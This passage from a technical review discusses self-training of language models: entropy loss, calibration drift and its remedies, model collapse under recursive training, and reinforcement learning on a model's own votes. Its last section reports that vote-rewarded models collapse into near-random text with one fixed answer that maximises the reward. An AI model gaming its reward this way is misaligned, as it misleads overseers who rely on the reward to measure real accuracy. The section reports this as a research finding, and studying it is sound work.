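The standard loop departs from the proof's assumptions in two ways. The first is that it generates answers with top-p sampling, a common setting that drops the least likely tokens, so its samples are not exact. At top-p = 0.95, the sampler keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 0.95. If one token already has a probability of 0.96, the sampler always picks it. Training then pushes that token's logit up with a strength of 0.04 every time, without the rare large downward pushes that would occur if other tokens were sampled. The sampler had only one token to pick from at 73% of the steps in the starting model's answers and at 90% in the fifth-round model's, so truncation has a stronger effect as the model becomes more confident.

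The loop also trains on each answer twice. Suppose a question has two answers that the model considers equally likely. The loop samples one at random and raises its probability. Averaged over many runs, each answer's probability stays at 50%, but the model in each run becomes more confident. With a learning rate of 0.8 on one answer's logit, a single pass raises the sampled answer to 60% and lowers the entropy by 3%. A second pass raises it to 67% and brings the total entropy loss to 9%, about three times the loss from one pass.

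Sumit and colleagues removed these two features separately and then together. In the standard loop, the average entropy per token of the model's training answers fell by 60% over four rounds, from 0.293 to 0.117. The model kept 79.5% of its entropy per round in this loop, compared with 85.6% with exact sampling and 94.4% with a single pass. Repetition seems to cause most of the loss. A single pass also means less training, which could explain part of its gain, but a model that trained twice on a random half of the answers, for the same number of steps, kept only 88.1%. With both changes, the entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 in the first round and 0.296 in the last. That result comes from a single seed, but it matches the proof's prediction.

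An earlier experiment fits this account. In *Collapse of Self-Trained Language Models*, Herel and Mikolov (2024) trained GPT-2, an older model, on its own text, one passage at a time, until it produced only repeated phrases. This took 133 updates in the run they print, and it happened sooner at higher learning rates. They sampled at a temperature of 0.8 from only the 500 most likely tokens, so their samples were also less varied than the model's own distribution.

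The model became miscalibrated on the test even though its entropy on the training answers stayed flat. With a single pass and exact samples, it drifted by −0.073, toward underconfidence. Sumit and colleagues suggest that training on tokens the model already predicts confidently raises its confidence, while giving more weight to tokens it is unsure of lowers it. The standard loop with a single pass drifted less, by −0.017.

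### Sharpening on purpose

Changing a model's probabilities can be useful even without new information. Zhang, Bai and colleagues had models write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, sampling with an altered temperature and truncation, and then trained each model on its own unchecked solutions. The share of test problems that Qwen3-30B solved on its first attempt rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. Changing the original model's temperature at test time never raised that share above 43.5%.

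The paper's explanation is that only one token is right at some points in code, while several would work at others. Training on truncated samples removes unlikely tokens at the first kind of point and leaves several options open at the second. Even when samples were drawn at a temperature of 2 without truncation, and about 62% of them contained no code, training on them still raised the score to 48.1%. The experiment shows that a model can make better use of what it has already learned, but it measured coding success and not calibration.

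The sampling temperature sets the direction of such changes. *A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) describes a method that samples at a lower temperature than it trains at, so likely tokens appear more often than their training probabilities imply. *When Should Self-Training Be Reversed?* (2026) proves that training on samples sharpened this way lowers the model's Rényi entropy, a generalised measure of entropy. Reversing the update raises the entropy, which can help or hurt depending on the current model. Similarly, inflation helps a filter only when its spread is too small.

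### What each remedy changed

Sumit and colleagues tested several remedies, most of which change the loss:

- An entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading its probabilities more widely.
- Truncated cross-entropy ignores any token that the model already gives a probability above 0.9.
- Focal loss multiplies the loss on each token by (1 − p)^γ. With γ = 2, a token with a probability of 0.9 counts for 1% of its usual weight and one with 0.5 for 25%.

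They also trained on two exact samples for each question. In another version, they replaced half of the model's answers with the reference answers that came with the questions. The table gives averages over three seeds after five rounds.

| Version of the loop | Entropy kept per round | Calibration drift | AUROC | Accuracy of the most confident fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 0 | 0.711 | 0.867 |
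| Standard loop | 0.795 | +0.049 | 0.704 | 0.800 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.858 | 0.000 | 0.715 | 0.831 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | 0.833 | −0.019 | 0.714 | 0.831 |
| Single pass | 0.944 | −0.017 | 0.727 | 0.844 |
| Random half of the answers, twice | 0.881 | −0.003 | 0.721 | 0.817 |
| Focal loss | 0.969 | −0.132 | 0.742 | 0.908 |
| Two exact samples per question | 0.902 | −0.069 | 0.742 | 0.883 |
| Half reference answers | 1.313 | −0.190 | 0.720 | 0.881 |

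The entropy bonus, truncated cross-entropy and the single pass kept the model close to calibrated but did not clearly improve its discrimination. Focal loss and two samples per question improved discrimination but made the model underconfident. None of the five methods changed accuracy much.

Focal loss lowers confidence by design, because reporting the true probabilities does not minimise it. If an answer is right 90% of the time, the confidence that minimises focal loss with γ = 2 is about 69%. Using two samples per question may improve discrimination, because the samples tend to disagree where the model is unsure. Training then lowers the model's confidence on those questions and leaves it high where the samples agree.

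Adding reference answers overcorrected the model's overconfidence the most, leaving it underconfident, with a confidence of about 38% and an accuracy of 57%. This happened even though the reference answers are the only outside information in the table and mixing in real data is the standard defence against model collapse. By the uncalibrated measure, this was the largest improvement of any version run with three seeds.

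These comparisons are tentative because they come from one small model and one set of 600 questions, with three seeds each, and Sumit and colleagues did not correct their significance tests for the number of comparisons. Focal loss's lead over the random half of the answers could be chance, so it is unclear whether focal loss improves discrimination by its design or just by training the model less. Sumit and colleagues originally set out to test whether calibration gets worse before accuracy does, but they got a clear result in only one of three seeds. They drew the distinction between overall confidence and discrimination only after seeing the data.

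### Selection by the model's own confidence

A developer without an answer key might train only on the answers the model is most confident about. Fu and colleagues proved in 2025 that this kind of filter prevents collapse in the setting they analysed, where the original model scores several candidate answers to each question.

Sumit and colleagues tried a simpler rule, keeping the more confident half of each round's answers. The drift was +0.046, compared with −0.003 when they kept a random half, and the model lost entropy faster. This result comes from one seed and one selection rule, but the direction makes sense because the rule picks the lowest-entropy answers.

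A model's confidence in its own answers is also biased. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that models gave their own answers up to 26% more confidence than identical answers that appeared to come from a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence without retraining. A developer who selects answers by confidence could present them this way when scoring them, although nobody has shown that this would stop the loop from sharpening.

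### Recalibration by entropy matching

If self-training mostly changes a model's overall confidence, a developer should be able to undo the change with one new temperature per round. Fitting a temperature usually requires correct answers, but Sumit and colleagues chose the temperature at which the model's average entropy on the test questions equalled that of the calibrated starting model. Entropy rises steadily with temperature, so only one temperature matches a given target, and *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds such a temperature by binary search.

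They measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. For focal loss, the error was 0.147 with the original temperature, 0.094 after entropy matching and 0.091 with a temperature fitted on correct answers. For half reference answers, the corresponding errors were 0.192, 0.074 and 0.078. Entropy matching came within 0.010 of the fitted temperature's error in every version except label smoothing, which they ran with a single seed. It also worked on a model with 8 billion weights, though they did not test most of the remedies there.

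Entropy matching needs no labels in later rounds, but the developer has to be able to trust the starting model's calibration, and in this experiment that required labels to fit the first temperature. The method also assumes that the model's average uncertainty should stay the same, which was safe here because accuracy hardly changed. If accuracy had fallen from 57% to 40%, matching the old entropy would have left average confidence near 57%, and the procedure would not have detected the error. If accuracy had risen substantially, the model would have ended up underconfident for the same reason.

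Sumit and colleagues adapted the idea from *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which uses the pretrained version of a chat model as the trusted reference because it tends to be better calibrated. Matching the chat model's probabilities as closely as possible to the pretrained model's makes the temperature too high when the two models prefer different answers. If there are four options and the pretrained model gives the chat model's choice less than 25%, the best-matching temperature for that question is infinite.

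Luo and colleagues therefore fit the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same answer. For Gemma-3-12B, this lowered the calibration error, averaged over 57 subjects, from 23.7% to 8.6%, slightly better than the 9.8% from a temperature fitted on correct answers. Using the pretrained Gemma as the reference for a different model, GPT-4o, lowered GPT-4o's error on medical questions from 21.2% to 7.0%.

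### Temperature compared with inflation

A temperature above 1 and an inflation factor above 1 each use a single number to widen the stated uncertainty, and either can widen it too much. Inflating the covariance P also raises the filter's gain, so the next observation has more effect. But applying a temperature after training changes only the model's reported confidence, leaving its weights and its response to the next correction unchanged.

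Rescaling with a temperature lowers the confidence of right and wrong answers alike, so most of the extra mistakes among the standard loop's most confident answers would remain after recalibration. It can slightly change how the questions rank by confidence, because its effect depends on how the model spreads the rest of its probability. After entropy matching, AUROC was 0.750 for focal loss and 0.699 for the standard loop. Focal loss followed by entropy matching was therefore the best combination that Sumit and colleagues found, with better discrimination than the standard loop and about the same calibration error.

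A closer counterpart to inflation acts during training. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *ForTIFAI*, the source of truncated cross-entropy, explain it with a loop that fits a bell curve to samples from the previous round's bell curve. If biased sampling keeps only a fraction λ of the variance each round, the variance shrinks towards zero. Training only on samples at least a standard deviations from the mean multiplies it by

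η(a) = 1 + a φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a))

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. The variance then changes by a factor of λ × η(a) per round. (Here λ is the loss, and η does the job of the inflation factor.) If λ is 0.9, discarding the 10% of samples nearest the mean makes the product almost exactly 1. Discarding 20% makes it 1.12, and the variance grows almost tenfold in 20 rounds. The right amount depends on λ, and the samples do not reveal what the variance ought to be.

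Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tested truncated cross-entropy on small language models, adding some human-written text at every stage. By their measure, the models lasted 2.3 times as long before they failed. After the last stage, a Llama model with about a billion weights correctly answered 68% of the questions about its earliest training text, compared with 64% for ordinary training. Guessing would give 50%. They measured knowledge and ability, not calibration, but Sumit and colleagues' results suggest that the method also keeps confidence roughly steady.

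### Overconfidence in related loops

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied a loop that mostly leaves the weights unchanged. The model answers a question, writes feedback on its answer and revises it, for several rounds. They tested Llama-2-7B and a reasoning model with 8 billion weights on multiple-choice questions, and found that overconfidence tended to grow over the rounds. So a model can become overconfident from its own output even without repeated training.

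They also compared when to recalibrate. A single calibration after all the rounds gave the lowest error. Calibrating only at the start worked poorly, much as the original temperature in Sumit and colleagues' loop became outdated. (The abstract of *Beyond Accuracy* instead recommends calibrating at every round, but the results and conclusion favour the end.)

Extra information during training does not necessarily prevent overconfidence. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined methods in which a model learns to imitate a copy of itself that sees a hint, such as a worked solution. On science questions, one such method raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 31% to 49%, but the model stated an average confidence of 97%. It had learned the confidence of a copy that could see the solution. When they trained it to state its measured success rate instead, its average confidence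 fell to 38%, about 12 points too low. With another method of this type, the same correction left confidence only 3 points too low. The correction requires some way to check the answers.

Researchers who trained image classifiers on pseudo-labels had met this problem years earlier and called it confirmation bias. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, describe how wrong pseudo-labels raise a classifier's confidence in its mistakes and make it resist later changes. With 4,000 labelled images, plain pseudo-labelling had an error rate of 11.4% on a standard ten-class test. Mixup, which trains the classifier on blends of two images with labels blended in the same proportion, lowered this to 7.2%.

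With only 500 labelled images, mixup was not enough, and the error rate was 32.1%. A training batch of 100 images contained about one real label, which the 99 pseudo-labels could easily outweigh. Arazo and colleagues therefore guaranteed a minimum number of labelled images in every batch. One minimum they tried, 16, raises the share of real labels from about 1% to 16%. Unlike a temperature, this gives outside evidence more weight during training, as a larger gain does in a filter.

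## Model collapse and recovery with real data

The fine-tuning loop in the previous section ran for only five rounds. In a longer loop, chance differences between samples can build up until the model loses almost all its variety, even if the average update is zero. A bell curve is the simplest model in which this happens.

### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

Suppose a developer fits a bell curve to real data, draws n samples from the curve, fits a new curve to those samples alone, and repeats. Each cycle is one generation. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the samples' average squared distance from their own mean. The samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the expected variance shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/n per generation. With n = 100, the share left after 100 generations is

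0.99^100 = 0.37

As the curve loses variance, its mean drifts from the true mean, because each new mean differs a little from the last by chance. After 100 generations, the average squared error of the mean is 63% of the original variance, exactly the share that the curve has lost. Like a diverged filter, the curve ends up very overconfident, as a spike typically about one original standard deviation from the true mean.

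Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias, so the expected variance stays at its original value, but in almost every run the variance still shrinks to zero. For example, if the variance rose or fell by half in each generation with equal probability, after two generations it would be 2.25, 0.75, 0.75 or 0.25 times the original. The average of these outcomes is 1, but three of the four are below 1. With n = 100 the fluctuations are much smaller, yet a typical run keeps only about 36% of its variance after 100 generations and 0.004% after 1,000. A few runs with very large variances keep the average at its original value.

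An ensemble filter also loses spread through sampling, but its forecast step usually restores some. The bell curve has no such step, so only drawing more samples slows the decline. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, show that the time to collapse grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples, n. Similarly, they found that a word appearing 100 times in the original text has at least a 63% chance of surviving 100 generations.

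Ott (2025) proves in *Context Collapse* that the variance goes to zero unless the sample sizes grow fast enough for the sum 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … to stay finite. Sizes of 100, 200, 300 and so on grow too slowly. With sizes of 100, 400, 900 and so on, the sum stays finite and a typical run loses less than 2% of its variance in total, but the hundredth generation needs a million samples. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) also describes a trade-off between accuracy and the amount of computation.

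### Collapse in image and language models

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made model collapse widely known with a paper in *Nature*, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They found that indiscriminate training on model-generated content causes "irreversible defects", beginning with the loss of rare content.

Real models can degrade much faster than the bell curve does. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) reports clear damage in image generators within five generations. For example, a faint cross-hatched pattern in generated faces grew stronger with each generation. One reason is that developers rarely sample exactly, so each generation loses some variety however large n is. In the experiments, exact sampling lost both quality and variety, while sampling closer to the typical image preserved quality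 but lost variety faster.

Alemohammad and colleagues also compared two ways of adding real data. Reusing the same real images in every generation slowed the decline but did not stop it. Adding enough fresh real images in every generation stopped the decline, and the model's quality settled at a level that did not depend on how good the first model had been. Similarly, the influence of the starting estimate fades in a filter with a gain above zero.

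### Keeping the old data

In most of these loops, each generation's synthetic data replaced the previous generation's data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in 2024 that a loop avoids collapse if each generation trains on the original real data and all the synthetic data produced so far.

*From Collapse to Improvement* (Bakshi and Chakraborty, 2026) calculates how much accumulating data helps a very simple language model, a table of next-word probabilities. If each generation trains only on n new synthetic examples, its average squared error grows to n times that of the first model. If it trains on all the data so far, the error levels off at no more than about 2.6 times the first model's. But accumulation can't improve on the best use of the original data, because the synthetic data contain no new information about real text.

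Accumulation works because batch number t makes up only 1/t of the training data. Its sampling error shifts the model by an amount proportional to 1/t, and the squares of these shifts have a finite sum. The gain of the water tank's filter fell in the same way, which did harm because the new readings contained information about the tank. Here the decline protects the model from data that contain no new information. It would also slow the model's response to real data, since after 99 batches of equal size, a new real batch would make up only 1% of the training set.

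Alemohammad and colleagues trained each generation of an image generator on a fixed set of real faces and a growing pool of synthetic ones, but the generator kept getting worse. This is consistent with the theory, because an error that eventually levels off can rise for several generations first.

### How much fresh data is enough

Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, proves that any steady outside source changes where the loop ends up, however small the source is. Suppose a fraction a of each generation's data is fresh and real. Averaged over many runs, the fitted distribution then follows

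new average = a × truth + (1 − a) × old average

so any deviation from the truth shrinks by a factor of 1 − a per generation. At a = 5%, it halves in about 14 generations. With no outside source, the distribution ends up as a single point, and the model produces the same output every time.

This result concerns the average, and each individual model is noisier than one trained on real data alone. Bakshi and Chakraborty give the size of the noise for their next-word table. If n and a stay constant, the squared error settles at

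first model's error / (1 − (1 − 1/n)(1 − a)²)

The table applies this to generations of 1,000 examples. The last column shows how many real examples would give the same accuracy without any synthetic data.

| Fresh real examples per 1,000 | Settled error, relative to the first model | Equivalent number of real examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1 | 334 | 3 |
| 10 | 48 | 21 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 191 |
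| 500 | 1.3 | 750 |

A little real data prevents complete collapse but leaves a poor model. When new real data make up a small share of each generation's training set, the loop ends up about as accurate as a model trained on twice as many real examples as each generation receives. The synthetic data therefore preserve only a little information from earlier generations.

The error can fall to zero if the number of examples also grows with each generation. It does so for any constant share of fresh data, and even if the share falls as 1/t, provided that the total number of examples grows as t². Even with the falling share, the developer needs more real examples in each generation than in the last.

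Bakshi and Chakraborty also trained a small GPT-2-style model on film plots for ten rounds. The model collapsed when trained only on synthetic plots, but not when they accumulated data or added fresh plots. They give the share of fresh plots in one run as both a quarter and three quarters, so the experiment cannot be used to test the formula.

### Imperfect verifiers

Outside information can also come from a verifier, which is a person or another model that accepts or rejects each synthetic example. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies verifiers that are partly wrong. It proves that, for linear regression, a suitably designed loop converges to the verifier's own estimate of the parameters. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but does not change the end point.

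Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's belief centres on 10.5, and each round closes 20% of the gap between the model and 10.5. A model that starts at 9 reaches 10.01 after five rounds, with almost no error, but 10.48 after twenty. A developer who stopped measuring after five rounds would conclude that the loop works perfectly. The verifier acts as an anchor observation does in weather forecasting, and its bias limits the accuracy of the result.

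Yi and colleagues tested this with a generator of handwritten digits that began with only 500 real images. In each of 40 rounds, a verifier kept the 10% of synthetic images that looked most real. The generator improved quickly and then levelled off, whereas without a verifier it got much worse. With the verifier, its final FID, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, was 21.2, not far from the 17.6 of a generator trained on 60,000 real images.

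However, the best verifier was trained on 60,000 real images, 120 times as many as the generator. Verifiers trained on fewer real images gave smaller gains, and with some, the generator deteriorated. In a second test, a small language model wrote news summaries, and the verifier kept those that best matched the human-written ones. Scores rose for several rounds, then levelled off. In both tests, real data entered the loop through the verifier, and neither test shows what a verifier could do without a large amount of it.

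A developer could instead use a detector to remove synthetic examples from mixed data. If 10% of the data are real, and the detector keeps 90% of the real examples and 20% of the synthetic ones, the real share rises to a third. The method becomes less useful as the model improves, because good synthetic data are harder to distinguish from real data.

### Entropy as an early warning

Entropy is a natural measure to monitor for early signs of model collapse. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that image generators in a self-training loop gradually shift from producing new images to copying their training data. The entropy of the training images fell in every round, and its correlation with a measure of novelty (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.91.

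Shi and colleagues then chose training images that were as different from each other as possible. After eight rounds with accumulated data, this lowered the FID from 75.7 to 44.7. Part of the benefit probably came from real images, which the method chose more often because they were more spread out. In the test with faces, they made up 65% of the eighth training set, compared with 12.5% for random selection.

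*Silent Collapse* (Zhang, 2026) measured how far in advance entropy signals collapse. Zhang trained a small language model to write simple children's stories, then trained it on its own stories, which made up all of its training text from generation 4 onwards. Zhang tracked the model's average entropy on 2,000 fixed prompts and its perplexity on real stories. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between at each step, so lower is better.

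The warning came when entropy fell below half its starting value. Zhang counted a collapse as visible when perplexity rose above five times its lowest value so far and stayed there. Over five runs with different random seeds, the warning came at a median of generation 4 and the visible collapse at a median of generation 6. Zhang reports that the warning came first in all five runs, but the published quartiles imply that in at least one run it came at the same time as the collapse or after it.

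The length of the warning also depends on the thresholds. Zhang repeated the experiment with GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, and the table gives some of the results.

| Generation | Entropy, no real data reserved | Perplexity, no real data reserved | Entropy, 10% real data | Perplexity, 10% real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
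| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 | 1.98 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

In the run with no real data reserved, entropy fell below 1.74, half its starting value, in generation 4. This was three generations before perplexity passed five times its minimum, but perplexity had already doubled by generation 4, so monitoring it would have revealed the problem just as early. With 10% real data, entropy fell below the same threshold by generation 2 and no collapse followed, so this was a false alarm.

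Entropy can also fall because a model is learning. In the first two generations of the run that later collapsed, entropy fell by a quarter while perplexity improved from 30.9 to 23.0. Similarly, a filter's reported variance can fall because its estimates have improved or because it is overconfident, so engineers compare the variance with the innovations.

Checks on real categories can also miss a collapse. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained a generator on pictures of clothing in which bags were the rare class. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share.

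### A regulator driven by entropy

*Silent Collapse* also proposes a remedy, which uses less synthetic data when entropy falls. It computes a trust score,

trust = (latest entropy / starting entropy)²

with a minimum of 0.2 and a maximum of 1, and reduces the planned share of synthetic data accordingly. If entropy has fallen to 70% of its starting value, for example, trust is 0.49. This resembles the adaptive filters that raise the gain when something looks wrong, except that the signal comes from the model's own confidence and not from outside observations.

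The regulator prevented collapse in all five runs on children's stories, but so did the simpler schedules that Zhang tried.

| Schedule | Average synthetic share | Final perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 89% | About 190 million |
| Entropy regulator | 27% | 11.9 |
| Trust scores in shuffled order | 29% | 11.6 |
| Constant share | 27% | 10.9 |
| Constant share | 50% | 13.7 |

Shuffling the regulator's trust scores did not make the results worse on average, although they varied more from run to run. The test therefore gave no evidence that the regulator's timing improved the average result. A constant share of 27% did slightly better than the regulator. Zhang points out that a developer would not have known to choose 27% in advance, but even a guess of 50% prevented collapse. Zhang also argues that adaptive regulation should be more useful when the quality of the data changes over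 time, which is plausible, but the experiments did not test it.

The benefit therefore seems to come from the real data. Synthetic text made up 27% of the training text on average, so the other 73% was apparently real, although Zhang describes the regulator as needing no continued supply of real data beyond a fixed set of prompts.

### Repairing a degraded model

Zhang also tested how well a degraded model responds to correction. Zhang took the models from generations 2, 4, 6 and 8 of one of the unregulated runs and trained each on a mix of synthetic stories and a small share of real ones. The table shows their perplexity after this training.

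| Repair | Generation 2 | Generation 4 | Generation 6 | Generation 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% real data, 400 steps | 64 | 57 | 92 | 124 |
| 2% real data, 800 steps | 51 | 45 | 54 | 61 |
| 10% real data, 1,600 steps | 41 | 37 | 38 | 39 |

After the weakest repair, the model from generation 8 was about twice as bad as the one from generation 2, but after the strongest repair, the generation made little difference. The strongest repair used four times as many training steps as the weakest and twenty times the share of real data, so the test cannot separate the effects of the two.

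Zhang interprets the results as a progressive loss of recoverability, but a simpler explanation could be that later models start further from the truth. Suppose two models respond equally well to correction, each removing 10% of its remaining error at every step, but one starts with an error of 10 and the other with 20. After ten steps their errors still differ clearly, at 3.5 and 7.0, but after forty steps both are close to zero, at 0.15 and 0.30.

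A diverged filter, unlike the collapsed language model, recovers slowly however good its new readings are. After 99 readings at a constant temperature, the water tank's filter covers only 9% of a sudden jump after ten more readings and 29% after forty. The language model had received no real stories since generation 4, and when Zhang supplied enough of them, even the model from generation 8 improved about as much as the earlier ones. The main remedy for a collapsed model of this kind is to supply the missing observations, and there is no evidence in these results that it needs a higher gain first.

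However, the repair was incomplete. A perplexity of 37 to 41 is still more than three times that of the regulated models on the same kind of stories, which may be because 90% of the repair data was synthetic. The test also used a single run, and the model from generation 2 recovered less well than the one from generation 4 at every strength, which neither explanation predicts. Zhang reports that models with nearly the same perplexity recovered very differently. That would be better evidence of a real loss of responsiveness, but the paper's tables do not include the comparison.

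## Reinforcement learning from a model's own votes

A developer without an answer key can still use reinforcement learning by rewarding a model for agreeing with itself. In short runs, this often improves accuracy about as much as rewarding correct answers does. In longer runs, accuracy usually falls while the reward keeps rising.

### Rewards without an answer key

The simplest such reward comes from a majority vote. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had a model answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer as the label. It then trained the model on 32 of these attempts, with a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions without the correct answers.

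Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward self-certainty instead, in a method called Intuitor. Self-certainty measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from being equal:

−(1/V) Σ ln(V × p)

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and the sum runs over all of them. The reward is the average over the whole answer. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities score 0, and probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% score 2.1.

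Entropy minimisation rewards low entropy directly. Grandvalet and Bengio used it for classifiers in 2004, and Agarwal and colleagues applied it to reasoning in language models in 2025. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports that minimising entropy on a single unlabelled example can match reinforcement learning with large labelled datasets.

### A vote of nine to seven

Suppose a model answers a question sixteen times. Nine attempts give the same wrong answer and seven give the right one. The developer takes the most common answer as the label, so the nine wrong attempts get a reward of 1 and the seven right ones get 0, the opposite of what an answer key would give.

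Many of these methods use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Here the average is 0.56 and the standard deviation 0.50, so each wrong attempt scores about +0.88 and each right one about −1.13. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

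He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give an upper limit on how far one update can move the majority answer's share p:

new share = p × c / (p × c + 1 − p)

The factor c is e^(1/β), where β is the strength of a penalty for changing the model. If c is 1.5 and the updates reach this limit, the wrong answer's share rises from 56% to 66%, 74% and 81% over the first three rounds and reaches 99% after ten. He and colleagues prove that the share approaches 100% if the majority answer never changes and every update makes it more likely. Like the refitted bell curve, this loop has no forecast step to restore the lost spread.

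The outcome of a single vote is partly chance. If the model gives the right answer with probability 7/16 on each attempt, that answer wins 22% of sixteen-attempt votes, and another 17% are ties. With 64 attempts, it wins only about 13%. A larger vote identifies the model's most probable answer more reliably, but that answer may still be wrong. In He and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with 32 attempts per question collapsed within 180 steps and one trained with 16 collapsed within 220, while runs with 8 or fewer stayed stable for a full pass through the data.

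### Early gains

If nine of the sixteen attempts had been right, the same process would have made the right answer almost certain. Suppose the right answer makes up 56% of the model's attempts on 60 of 100 questions, and 30% on the other 40, where one particular wrong answer is more common. The model's average accuracy is about 46%. If training makes it give the most common answer every time, its accuracy rises to 60%, but it now gives wrong answers to the other 40 questions with complete certainty.

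Zuo and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, and from 31.1% to 54.9% on average over four tests. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which had already been trained extensively in reasoning, improved from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME. A few scores fell slightly, such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a science test, which went from 29.1% to 27.7%.

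Training can raise a model's accuracy above that of its original majority votes. On another set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved during training in both its average attempt and its majority answer. Training on some questions evidently changed the model's answers to others.

Zhao and colleagues compared the rewards by training Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 maths problems. Accuracy on MATH500, a standard maths test, rose from 54.4% to 63.6% with either an answer key or votes, and to 61.2% with self-certainty. On a programming test, self-certainty raised the score from 9.3% to 15.3%, while the other two rewards slightly lowered it.

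Some early gains come from formatting. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, checked Qwen2.5-3B's answers to 496 maths questions, including correct answers that the automatic scoring had rejected for their format. After 20 steps of training, the number of badly formatted answers had fallen from 67 to 3. The number that scored as correct rose from 260 to 288, but the number that were actually correct fell from 291 to 289. After 40 steps, only 261 were correct. (The paper's text gives 235, which is the number of wrong answers.)

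### Later declines

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using its own votes from 32 attempts per question. On two of their three training sets, the model did about as well as one trained with an answer key. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while a model trained with the answer key kept improving.

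The vote reward jumped as accuracy fell. The collapsed model produced nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This maximizes a vote reward because sixteen identical answers always agree.

Zhang and colleagues found similar declines with self-certainty and entropy rewards. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, in percent, during training with self-certainty.

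| Model | Start | 20 steps | 80 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 58.3 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7 | 62.1 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2 | 63.0 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 62.1 | 49.6 |

Only the model with specialised maths training was still improving after 80 steps. The model that had already learned to follow instructions never improved. Zhang and colleagues also counted words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark where a model reconsiders. These words became about a third less frequent in Qwen3-1.7B. The model reconsidered needlessly at first, but later it stopped checking answers that were wrong.

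Evaluating a model on only one test can miss the decline. With an entropy reward, Qwen3-4B improved from 59.1% to 78.8% on MATH500 over 80 steps, but its score on the harder AIME 2025 problems fell from 50.0% to 30.8%.

He et al. tuned five rewards separately on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and found that nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. When the reward was based on votes, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings they could find. How the model failed depended on the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

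### When the majority is right

He et al. conclude that these rewards help when a model's confident answers are usually right. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 questions, one at a time, with an entropy reward. In 22 cases the model only became more certain of its original answer. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that on hard problems the right answer is often not the most common one. A wrong label does less harm when the wrong answers are scattered. If five of sixteen attempts share a wrong answer, two are right, and the other nine each give a different wrong answer, the label is wrong, but those nine still correctly receive no reward. In the vote of nine to seven, where the nine were wrong and the seven right, no attempt gets the correct reward.

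A developer could train only on questions with a clear majority, and *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes strict thresholds for this. A threshold of 75% would exclude the nine-to-seven vote but keep a question on which fifteen of sixteen attempts share the same mistake.

Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the one-third of the DAPO problems where its votes had the largest majorities. This prevented the collapse for three passes through the data, and the model did about as well as one trained on all the problems with the answer key. Using the answer key to choose the easiest third also worked.

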